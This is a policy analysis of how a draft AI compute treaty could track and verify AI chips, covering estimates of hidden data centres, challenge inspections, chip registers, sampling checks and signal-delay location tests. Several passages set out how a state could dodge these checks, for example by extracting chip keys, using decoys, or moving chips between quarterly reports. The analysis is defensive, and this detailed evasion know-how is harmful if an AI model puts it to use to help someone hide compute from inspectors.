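| Sites | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | Known | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 400 | 300 | 240 | 500 | 460 | 40 |
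| Large only | 150 | 140 | 140 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Small only | 250 | 160 | 100 | 400 | 310 | 90 |

When analysts estimate each group separately, the estimated number of missing clusters rises from 40 to 90, all of them small. The combined estimate was too low because the large sites made list A look more complete than it was.

Deliberate concealment has a stronger effect. If a state hides 100 more sites so that neither list could include them, the true total is 600, but the lists and the estimate don't change. The overlap provides information only about sites that both methods could have found.

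A small chance of discovery corrects only part of the error. Suppose each list has a 10% chance of finding each of those 100 sites. On average, each list gains 10 sites and the overlap gains one, so the estimate becomes 410 × 310 ÷ 241, or about 527. Analysts would estimate that 48 sites were missing from both lists, when the real number was 121.

Missed matches can push the estimate up. If staff fail to match 20 of the sites that appear on both lists, the overlap falls to 220 and the estimated total rises to 545. Matches are easy to miss when the lists lack addresses, or when one list counts a group of buildings as one site and the other counts each building.

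Epoch AI's two lists would be a poor pair, because it used the older one to find sites for the newer one. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a separate model of data centres, but it also uses satellite images and sells the results privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis can disagree even about well-known sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

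A better pair would combine a list from satellite images with one from sales records or informants, since a site that is invisible from above may still appear in a sales record or be known to an informant. Inspectors should still treat the resulting estimate of missing sites as a minimum. An estimate of 40 would be a good reason to keep looking, but inspectors couldn't conclude from an estimate of zero that the register is complete.

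### From a suspicion to an inspection

Once evidence points to a particular building, inspectors have to go inside. The MIRI draft treaty allows this through challenge inspections, which one state requests of a suspected site in another. The requesting state takes credible information to the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The Council can ask for more information, drop the matter or approve an inspection. If it approves one, the accused state must give access within 24 hours. Both states must accept the inspectors, and no state has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

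Because inspectors can visit only 20 sites a year, it is important to narrow down the list of suspected sites first. In the earlier example, satellite images alone produced about 100 false alarms. If the hidden cluster was also on the list and inspectors chose 20 sites at random, they would have about a 20% chance of finding it that year. Adding power data would reduce the false alarms to about five, and inspectors could visit every suspected site within a few months.

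The 24-hour delay may be long enough to empty a small site. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is 125 eight-chip servers. Five crews that each needed half an hour per server could remove them all in about 12 hours. The draft therefore lets officials watch the site during the delay and search people and vehicles that leave. This works only if the officials are already nearby when the Council announces its decision. Even if the chips were removed, the power lines and cooling would remain, and the owner would have to explain them.

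The more serious weakness is that the Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so each could block any inspection on its own territory. The procedure could work against a smaller country that both suspected, but it would fail between the two states themselves, where Scher and colleagues describe the fear of hidden chips as particularly acute.

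The draft bases its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but has the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused state cannot block an inspection by itself.

The argument for the veto is that a rival with an automatic right to inspect could use its requests to look inside military bases, and the United States and China may both be unwilling to sign a treaty that allows this. But a veto makes a refusal harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat non-cooperation as a presumed violation, as nuclear agreements do. Under the MIRI draft, however, a state that votes against an inspection has broken no rule, and it may be protecting a secret that has nothing to do with AI.

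Blocking an inspection could even make conflict more likely. The draft allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are meant as a last resort but don't need the Council's advance approval. A state that blocked a rival from inspecting a building would therefore have no vote on whether the rival attacked it. As a compromise, each party could demand a few inspections a year that nobody can veto, perhaps 5 of the 20, and the host could cover equipment unrelated to AI.

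## Keeping the register current

Even a register that listed every cluster correctly would contain errors by the next morning, because technicians replace faulty chips, owners sell some, and factories ship new ones. The people who know about these changes are rarely the ones who keep the register.

### The life of one chip

The table follows an invented chip from the packaging line to the recycler.

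| Date | Event | Who knows first | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Packaging and final test | Packaging company | New entry with an identifier |
| 20 January 2027 | Assembly into a server | Server builder | Server and slot |
| 1 February 2027 | Sale to a cloud company | Builder and buyer | Owner |
| 10 February 2027 | Shipment | Carrier, customs offices | Status: in transit |
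| 15 March 2027 | Installation | Operator | Hall, operator, start date |
| 8 August 2028 | Memory fault, removal for repair | Operator | Status and location |
| 8 August 2028 | Swap: a spare takes its slot | Operator's technician | The spare's server and slot |
| 2 October 2028 | Return from repair, to another site | Repair company, then operator | Hall, server and slot |
| May 2030 | Resale to a smaller company | Seller, broker, buyer | Owner, operator, location |
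| June 2031 | Bankruptcy of that company | Court, administrator, lenders | Who has to report |
| July 2031 | Storage | Warehouse company | Status and location |
| March 2032 | Scrapping | Recycler | End of the entry |

The chip's maker has good sales records but may hear only about the chip's packaging and repair. The operator hears of a fault within minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which software on every server checks the server's health, and a server that fails a check gets no new work until someone repairs it.

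Most of these alerts should not change the register. *HardwareDx* (2026) counts more than 100 replaceable parts in a data-centre machine, so a repair often leaves the AI chips in place. According to *AIReSim* (2026), most faulty servers first undergo automated repair, and some return to work still faulty. A record should therefore change when a chip leaves its slot rather than whenever software flags a problem.

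When one company transfers a chip to another, both need to report it, and the register lists the chip as in transit until the recipient confirms arrival. Belfield would hold the last recorded holder responsible if someone diverts a chip, which gives a seller good reason to report a sale promptly and press the buyer to confirm it. Being held responsible is a much weaker threat to a shell company with no assets.

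Bankruptcy is the hardest event to handle, because the company that should report may have no staff left. Owners under financial pressure may also sell their chips. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* describes operators who needed to rent out at least 70% of their capacity to break even but often managed less than 20%, and some of them removed their cards and sold them. These operators were not necessarily bankrupt, and some may only have been making room for newer chips, but an administrator with creditors to pay would be under at least as much pressure to sell quickly. The law could transfer the duty to report to the administrator and forbid any sale until the register's staff have confirmed the list of chips.

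### Registration at manufacture

An entry is easiest to create at the final test after packaging, when the die and its memory first work together as a chip and a test machine can read the identifier. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring earlier, when factories make the dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the die.

Tracking should start before dies are entered in the register, because many fail their tests and a factory can overstate how many. Suppose a factory makes 1 million dies and 15% are faulty. If it reports 20%, it can divert 50,000 good dies. Inspectors therefore have to count the rejects too, and watch the factory destroy them.

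Few companies would need monitoring. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support it. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

Memory deliveries provide a second count of chips. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of HBM, and memory makers deliver 6.6 million stacks to a packaging company that registers 1 million chips. The other 600,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Some will be in stock or will have been discarded with faulty chips, but the packaging company should be able to account for them.

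The draft would halt AI chip production at any factory without monitoring, but it could not enforce this in a state outside the agreement. Huawei's share of chip shipments in late 2025 was about 3%. If a state outside the agreement made 3% as many chips as the 10 million a year that the register recorded, it would have 300,000 unregistered chips a year, enough for seven clusters the size of cluster D. The chip balance would not reveal them, because it starts from the shipments that makers report.

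Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies make advanced chips is ending. This matters less for registration than for security features that engineers have yet to develop, because factories could start registering chips by their existing identifiers. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations, updated at every sale, is highly feasible in less than a year.

### How many chips need replacing

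If the world has 10 million registered chips and operators replace 5% of them each year, that is 500,000 replacements a year, or about 1,370 a day. If operators update the register every 90 days, about 123,000 replacements will build up between updates. Each replacement affects two entries, one for the chip removed and one for its replacement.

The 5% is an assumption, and it is hard to compare with published figures because most count failures, not replacements. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates a failure rate of about 9% a year from the Meta training run mentioned earlier, in which faults in GPUs or their memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions. But many faulty chips stay in use. According to two studies cited in *Leto* (2026), training could resume on the same hardware without a reset or repair after 22.7% of failures at ByteDance and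 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs. If the same shares applied to Meta, excluding these failures would reduce its 9% to 7% or 2.4% a year. Both are probably still higher than the replacement rate, because some of the remaining chips needed only a reset.

Raw failure counts can be misleading, as data from a smaller cluster show. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to an annual rate of 22%. Ten of the failures produced an Nvidia error code, and the listed remedy for all ten was a restart, a reset or a reboot.

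Other evidence ranges widely:

- Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, write that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day. If that is a daily rate, it equals 3.7% a year.
- *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing a repair by the vendor. These probably include parts other than GPUs.
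- *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of about 30% a year, taken from the Titan supercomputer of 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average.
- Goedecke, a blogger, reports a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. A server can stay in service for years while technicians replace the chips inside it, so the claim doesn't rule out a high replacement rate.

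A rate of 5% is plausible for current chips, but it could easily be half or twice that.

| Share replaced each year | Replacements a day | Replacements in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 550 | 49,000 |
| 5% | 1,370 | 123,000 |
| 9% | 2,470 | 222,000 |
| 30% | 8,220 | 740,000 |

New chips currently change the register far more than replacements do. Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 equalled roughly a fifth of the estimated world stock. Even if every chip were registered at the factory, a register updated quarterly could list the wrong location for up to a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

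### Live, daily and quarterly reports

The MIRI draft requires each state to submit an updated register at least every 90 days. This would suit companies, which already prepare accounts every quarter. But between updates, a cheater could move chips out of a declared cluster, train a model and return the chips. The table gives the number of H100s this would take at the FP8 rate used earlier, ignoring the time spent moving them.

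| Reports | Replacements waiting just before a report | H100s needed for 10²⁴ FLOP between reports | H100s needed for 10²⁶ FLOP between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live (every minute) | 1 | 17 million | 1.7 billion |
| Daily | 1,370 | 11,700 | 1.2 million |
| Every 90 days | 123,000 | 130 | 13,000 |

Daily reports would make this trick nearly useless, since nobody can move 11,700 chips twice and train a model on them in one day. The operator could still file false reports, but it would have to do so every day, and a surprise visit on any of those days could expose the lie.

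Live reporting adds little protection and many false alarms. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them caused by hardware, during a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. At that rate, ten million chips in 1.25 million eight-chip servers would have about 2,900 interruptions a day. If each one stopped a whole server from reporting, 23,000 chips a day would drop out of contact, 17 times as many as operators actually replaced. Rivals would also be able to see from a live feed when each cluster was having trouble.

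The best schedule is probably a daily report of chips that have entered or left a site, plus a full list every quarter. Operators could automate much of this reporting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every server must pass before it returns from repair. The test software could read the chips' identifiers and send them to the register without extra downtime.

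### Two weeks' notice before a chip moves

The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or between countries. The treaty's technical body must approve each transfer before it starts, and inspectors may watch. By default, the body approves sales within or between member states and refuses sales to anyone outside the agreement. In a safety or security emergency, the state can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

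If officials entered each approved transfer in the register immediately, most moves would appear there before the 90-day update. The draft doesn't require this, although it would take little extra work once the notices exist.

A fourteen-day notice period would not have to delay repairs, even though operators replace chips very quickly. Salpekar and colleagues keep a few spare GPUs on site so that a training job can continue within minutes. If the treaty exempted swaps inside a declared facility, the notice period would apply only to shipping the faulty chip out and bringing a new spare in.

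That delay would add little to the operator's costs. A cluster of 10,000 chips with a 5% annual replacement rate loses about 19 chips in 14 days, so the operator would need about 19 extra spares. At $30,000 each, these would cost $570,000, compared with $300 million for all 10,000 chips. Lablup's cluster already held a much larger share in reserve, 3 of its 63 servers. The notice period could also overlap with existing repair delays. On the cluster described in *SIGMA* (2025), repair times depended mainly on when outside technicians were available, and the notice period could run during that wait.

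If every faulty chip were sent away for repair and replaced from outside, officials would have to approve about 2,740 chip movements a day. The treaty could instead give standing approval to known routes between data centres and repair centres, and require a report for each pallet. Inspectors could then choose which shipments to watch.

Sales of whole clusters are rarer and take much longer than two weeks. In autumn 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions offered a used supercomputer with 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million. TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* notes that the listing advertised overnight delivery for $50, although moving 300 racks would take considerable planning. By comparison, the abolished AI Diffusion Rule would have required 60 days' notice for some moves.

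### Used chips

The eBay listing also shows how little a buyer may learn about a used cluster. iXBT's *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD* (2026) says the equipment came from a decommissioned hyperscale data centre, but that its former location and time in service were unclear. According to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*, the listing then ended without a confirmed sale. Without a register, outsiders cannot tell whether those 9,600 chips, equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, have a new owner or are still in a warehouse.

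Trade in used chips is becoming more organised. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a dedicated marketplace launched in July 2026. Compute Exchange (2026) says it has had requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, though it has an interest in making the market look large. Its service includes an independent check of a GPU's quality and condition before a sale closes, and the inspector could also confirm the chip's identifier and report the sale to the register.

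Analysts disagree about how many old chips will find buyers. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that the used market probably can't absorb them all, because new chips do far more work per watt and few buyers have the power and cooling to run old ones. It cites a fall of about 70% in the price of renting an H100 from its peak. But the broker Barkr reports that its index of resale prices reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. Barkr profits from this trade and bases its index on its own transactions and public listings. The Princeton note relies on rental prices from late 2025, so both could be right about their own period. If demand is strong, chips will spread to many new owners who may not know the rules, while weak demand will leave more of them in storage, without power and unable to report anything.

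Some buyers also take used machines apart, which would make a record tied to the original server useless. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* described a surge in demand for old A100s and H100s in 2025, with firms stripping them down and rebuilding them into custom systems. The United States also cannot easily regulate sales between foreign companies. Convergence Analysis thinks that to do so, it would have to expand its export rules drastically and threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, and expects US allies to object.

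The MIRI draft's register has a gap because it covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The owner of 9,600 A100s could sell them in 200 lots of 48 chips, each worth about 15 H100-equivalents. After 200 approved transfers, none of the chips would have to be in the register. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid registration, but owners ordinarily sell chips for other reasons. The draft assumes that few chips will remain outside registered clusters. That may be true when the register starts, but each such sale would add to the number outside. A simple remedy would be to keep each chip in the register until it is destroyed, whatever the size of its cluster.

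### Broken chips and proof of destruction

The draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Without this rule, an operator could report 1,000 working chips as broken and move them to a hidden site. The draft also lets the treaty's governing body limit yearly chip production to the amount needed for replacements and modest growth, which gives states a second reason to exaggerate failures. A state with 10 million chips that claimed a failure rate of 9% when the true rate was 5% could ask for 400,000 extra chips a year.

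The drawback is that the register overstates how many chips work. Suppose makers repair half of the 500,000 chips that operators remove each year, and the other 250,000 wait an average of 60 days for a certificate. At any time, about 41,000 broken chips would count as working, slightly more than cluster D holds. Inspectors would have to confirm that these chips were idle, which is simple if they are in one sealed store but tedious if they are on shelves in 500 data centres. Regional collection points would solve most of this inspection problem.

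The draft's ban on salvaging parts fits commercial practice less well, because repair companies take memory, boards and coolers from dead machines, and the Chinese firms that rebuild old GPUs depend on these parts. The treaty's technical body can authorise exceptions. It could reasonably allow the reuse of coolers and power supplies while requiring the destruction of the die and its memory.

### Signs that a register is going stale

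Staff can notice many outdated entries without leaving the office. Each sign has a harmless explanation as well as a serious one.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Serious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier at two sites | Late report of a move | Copied identifier |
| A silent chip, missing from all recent reports | Breakdown or storage | Diversion |
| A cluster whose chip list never changes | Operator resends an old file | Invented list |
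| A chip in transit for months | Buyer forgot to confirm arrival | Theft or smuggling on the way |
| A repair request from an unexpected place | Unreported resale | Smuggling |
| Far more failures than in similar clusters | Faulty batch or poor cooling | Working chips reported as broken |

A chip list that never changes is stronger evidence of an error in a large cluster than in a small one. If 5% of chips are replaced each year, a cluster of 10,000 should have about 123 replacements in 90 days, so a list that shows none is almost certainly wrong. A cluster of 100 chips has a 29% chance of going 90 days without a replacement, but less than a 1% chance of going a year. These odds assume that chips fail independently. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators kept a server out of a training job, so a small cluster with no bad servers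 might go unchanged for longer.

An operator who knew about this test could invent some replacements, so staff should compare the operator's reports with the maker's repair records. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs in which machines with confirmed faults go to repair or back to the supplier. If an operator reports 120 replacements and the maker has received only 15 chips, the operator should be able to show where the other 105 are.

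Missing reports do more damage in the long run than late ones. With quarterly updates, an average of about 62,000 replacements are waiting to be recorded at any time, but each update clears them. If operators never report 10% of replacements, 50,000 more go unrecorded every year, outnumbering the late ones after 15 months and reaching 250,000 after five years. More frequent reports would not help if they listed only changes, because an operator who forgot to report a replacement would have no reason to include it in a later report. A new export of every chip identifier each quarter would reveal the forgotten replacements, provided the operator's software reads the identifiers from the chips instead of copying them from the previous report.

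## Checking that registered chips are where the register says

An operator's software can read every chip identifier in a hall and send the register a new list each quarter, but that list is self-reported. Inspectors can check it by visiting the hall or testing the chips remotely. Scher and Thiergart note that visits could start immediately if states granted access, while remote tests probably need chips with better security.

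### Inspecting a hall of 20,000 chips

Suppose the register lists 20,000 H100s in one hall. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they fill 2,500 servers in 625 racks. At 1.2 kW per chip, the site should draw about 24 MW at full load.

When the inspectors arrive, the operator gives them a fresh list of the chips and the slot each one occupies. Nobody may take hardware out of the building until the inspection is over. Both sides keep a copy of the list so that the operator can't learn which chips the inspectors want to see and then delete any it is unable to produce. A fresh list also avoids false alarms. If technicians replace 5% of chips a year, a 90-day-old report would list about 250 of the 20,000 chips that have since been removed, and each would look as if it had been diverted.

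The inspectors then walk through the hall with its floor plan, count the racks and look for rooms the plan omits. They also compare the electricity meter with the expected load. These checks are quick, but they reveal only large gaps. If 2,000 chips were missing, about 62 racks would be empty and the peak load would be 2.4 MW too low. If 200 were missing, the load would fall by only 1%, which is less than the ordinary change when a large training job ends. An operator could also hide a large gap by filling the empty racks with other computers.

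To find smaller gaps, the inspectors pick chips from the list at random. Neither side should be able to predict or control the choice. An operator who knew the choice in advance could prepare those servers, and the host state may worry that inspectors will choose machines that hold secrets. Each side can write down a secret number before either reveals its own, and a program can then combine the two numbers to select the chips.

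For each selected chip, the inspectors connect their own equipment to the server, read the identifier and compare it with the list. They also ask the chip to sign a fresh random number with its secret key. They should disconnect the server from every other network during this test, because it could otherwise forward the request to a chip elsewhere. An A100 or another older chip may have no suitable key. Inspectors could instead give it a calculation that a cheaper card would not finish in time, but this would show only that the chip was fast enough, not which chip it was.

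In charges announced in March 2026, the US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants misled a server manufacturer's compliance team by presenting non-working replicas for inspection. Whatever the courts decide, inspectors should check that a machine works and has the right chip inside, because a count of boxes or a serial number on a label proves neither.

Looking for a sample of chips from the register can reveal only missing chips. To find unregistered ones, inspectors also have to pick some servers from the hall floor and look up their chips in the register. Otherwise, an operator might keep 21,000 chips in a hall registered for 20,000 and pass every test.

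### How many chips to check

Suppose 200 of the 20,000 chips are missing. The first chip the inspectors pick has a 19,800 in 20,000 chance of being present, or 99%. If it is there, the chance for the next one is 19,799 in 19,999, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that every chip in the sample is present. That probability is 37% after 100 checks and falls just below 5% after 296, so 296 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

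If *N* is the number of registered chips and *M* the number missing, this formula gives a close approximation to the sample needed for a 95% chance:

sample = (*N* − (*M* − 1) ÷ 2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/*M*))

For 200 missing chips, this is 19,900.5 × 0.01487, or 296. For 16 missing chips, it is 19,992.5 × 0.1708, or about 3,400.

The next table adds the work if inspectors have to open servers and read the chips' labels, at 20 minutes per server. It assumes that the cheater removed whole servers, the hardest pattern to find, and that inspectors read the labels on all eight chips in each server they open.

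| Chips missing | Chips to check | Share of the hall | Servers to open | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29 | 0.1% | 29 | 10 |
| 200 | 296 | 1.5% | 281 | 94 |
| 16 | 3,414 | 17% | 1,941 | 647 |

Opening all 2,500 servers would take 833 hours, so sampling saves less than a quarter of the work when only 16 chips are missing. This problem is unavoidable when the registration threshold is low. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of 17 H100s must be registered, so inspectors who wanted to rule out even one such cluster would have to look for about this many missing chips.

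To have a 95% chance of detecting missing chips, inspectors need to check a share of the chips roughly equal to three divided by the number missing. The size of the hall hardly affects this share, and the same rule works for a whole country. If a state had 10 million registered chips and 40,000 of them were missing, enough for cluster D, inspectors would need about 750 checks spread randomly over all 10 million. If only 16 were missing, they would need about 1.7 million checks. They could do that many only through software, and it would then make more sense to test every chip.

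Small samples are still useful against someone who takes a few chips from many places. The 296 checks have a 21% chance of exposing a gap of 16 chips in one hall. If an owner took 16 from each of ten such halls, inspectors would have a 91% chance of finding at least one gap. An owner could easily take enough chips for one small cluster without being noticed, but would risk being caught assembling a large one this way.

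These figures assume that inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing. If the operator had replaced the 200 missing chips with decoys, and each decoy had a 50% chance of passing the test, the sample would have to double to about 600. A clean result from 296 checks means only that inspectors would probably have found a problem if 200 or more chips were missing, not that all 20,000 are there.

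### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

A count is accurate only for the day inspectors make it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave the data centre. If the cameras cover every exit and the recordings are complete, inspectors can start their next visit from the previous count and check only what has come in or gone out since.

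Cameras suit a working hall better than seals, which are tags that nobody can open without leaving visible damage. In the example, technicians replace about 1,000 chips a year, or nearly three a day, and would have to break a seal each time. Seals are more useful where nothing should change, such as a store of spare chips, a cage of broken ones awaiting destruction, or a container in transit. They are also useful on the cameras.

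One person can carry a chip module, so the staff doors need cameras as well as the loading bay. Operators will object to cameras that can see screens or cabling, so the cameras should point at the exits, not at the machines. Each camera needs its own key to sign its recordings, or someone could substitute footage from a week when no chips were removed. If a power cut or anything else interrupted the recordings, inspectors would have to check a sample of the chips in the hall again.

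A remote video inspection is cheaper than a visit. An employee carries a camera through the hall while an inspector on the call tells them where to go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that video is easier to fake than an in-person visit, for instance with AI-generated footage. The inspector could ask for a signature from each chip on screen, but the signature would come from the chip, not the video, so the video would add little.

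Without permanent cameras, inspectors have to rely on surprise visits. Suppose an operator moves 13,000 chips out of a hall for 90 days, which is roughly what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between quarterly reports required in the earlier example. If inspectors come at random times, on average four times a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one visit falls within those 90 days. With twelve visits a year the chance is 95%, but a register of 1,000 large sites would then need 12,000 visits a year. IAPS considers on-site inspections effective but better reserved for high-risk exports because they are costly and labour-intensive.

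### Locating a chip by signal delay

Shipping papers don't reliably show where a chip is. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents naming Malaysia and Singapore. Location verification checks the chips themselves, and the method with the most support measures how long a signal takes to reach them.

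A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of the speed of light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and each switch along the route adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Congestion can only add more delay, so the landmark can send several requests and use the fastest reply. A cheater can also add delay, but cannot make a signal exceed its maximum speed. The test can therefore prove that a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark, but not that it is beyond that distance.

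Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives the signed reply in 10 ms. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or a large part of Indonesia. With landmarks in several cities, inspectors can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

The 1,000 km limit applies only if the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals, and laser signals between satellites, are about 50% faster, so a state with such a link could answer from 1,500 km away in the same time. Hainan would still be too far away in this example, but inspectors checking a state should use the longer distance.

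Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, claims in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the US bill, that signal delay can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). PC Gamer, in *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, doubts that it can do more than identify the country. Both may be right, because the accuracy depends on how close the landmark is. To show that a chip is within 80 km of the landmark, the whole exchange must take no more than 0.8 ms, including any cable detours and the time the chip needs to sign.

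Each extra millisecond of response time adds 100 km to the possible distance. If a chip takes 3 ms to sign, inspectors could subtract that time from the measurement. But a cheater who extracted the key and signed in 1 ms on a faster machine would gain 2 ms, enough to answer from 200 km farther away. It is safer to subtract nothing and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

### What the method needs and where it fails

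Like any check based on signatures, this one fails if someone extracts the keys. A state that had the keys of 2,000 chips could move the chips to a hidden site and leave one small computer in the declared hall to send all their replies on time.

Tee and Happel propose using hardware fingerprints for this test so that it no longer depends on a key. But their test program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. At 100 km per millisecond, if inspectors allowed that much time, the chip could be anywhere on Earth, so they would need a much faster fingerprint or to know very precisely how long the test should take. Scher and Thiergart also mention adding a second processor beside an existing chip to confirm its location. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody could separate the two.

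The landmarks also need protection. A state that controlled a landmark on its territory could move it next to the hidden chips or falsify its clock. Landmark servers are inexpensive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For 10 million chips, the higher figure is $1.25 per chip per year. The servers would probably cost more under a treaty, because both sides would want to guard them or run their own.

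The chip also has to be switched on and connected. In the worked chip balance, 300,000 of 10 million chips were in stock or in transit and would not respond. Another 41,000 broken chips might be waiting for officials to certify their destruction. These 341,000 chips are more than eight times as many as cluster D needs, so a hidden cluster could easily go unnoticed among chips that are offline for harmless reasons. Inspectors would have to check that stored chips are in their sealed rooms, and visit the places where many working chips had stopped responding at once.

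Some data centres are cut off from outside networks to protect what they hold. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says these sites could rely on the on-site audits that the US bill allows. The exception is sensible, but the sites that use it are likely to include those a rival most wants to check.

The method's accuracy matters most for chips that stay inside the country. Suppose a state moves chips from a declared hall to a tunnel 50 km away and connects the two by cable. The cable adds only 0.5 ms to the round trip, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary network delay. A landmark inside the hall would not solve this if signing alone takes several milliseconds. Signal delay is therefore much better at showing that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China than at showing that a Chinese or American chip is still in its registered building.

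CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways to locate exported chips and found that signal delay and physical inspections were the two best. It found signal delay more cost-effective and concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. This conclusion is convincing for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. A treaty between states with large chip stocks would need many more inspections, because a state that cheated would have no reason to send its chips abroad.

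Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also lists satellite positioning built into the chip and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. Satellite signals are weak indoors and can be faked, and nobody can add a receiver to a chip after it leaves the factory. Geofencing would restrict a chip's use as well as check its location, so buyers have more reason to object to it.

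### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The best-documented system in use is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If all of them were Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, they would make up roughly 1% of the world's estimated AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's larger total.

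According to Nvidia's technical description of May 2026, the operator installs a small program on each GPU server. The program sends data on the chips and their temperature, power use and any faults to Nvidia's cloud service. It can read the server's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published its source code so that operators can see what it collects. Every day, or on request, the GPU also signs measurements of its firmware and configuration. Another Nvidia service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

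These signed checks work on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. In the hall of 20,000 H100s, Fleet Intelligence could list the chips but could not supply signed proof that they were genuine. Hopper chips contain a key, so Nvidia may be able to add the checks later. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was looking for ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100.

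It is less clear how the service locates a chip. TRT World cites an Nvidia official as saying that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. But the May 2026 technical description, which covers the identity check in detail, does not mention measuring delays. It says operators can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the operator enters that location, the service provides no evidence of it beyond the operator's own declaration. Any government that wants to rely on the result should ask Nvidia which method produced it.

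Nvidia also claims less for its tool than some reports do. According to its announcement, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, whereas the Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes software that itself verifies where each chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the service, so an auditor might have to get the data from the company under investigation.

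When Nvidia's monitoring service was still voluntary, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. Nvidia now requires it for neoclouds outside the United States. The Korea Times notes that Nvidia announced this requirement a day before its chief executive was due to answer questions from three congressional committees, so the company had a strong incentive to appear strict. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties.

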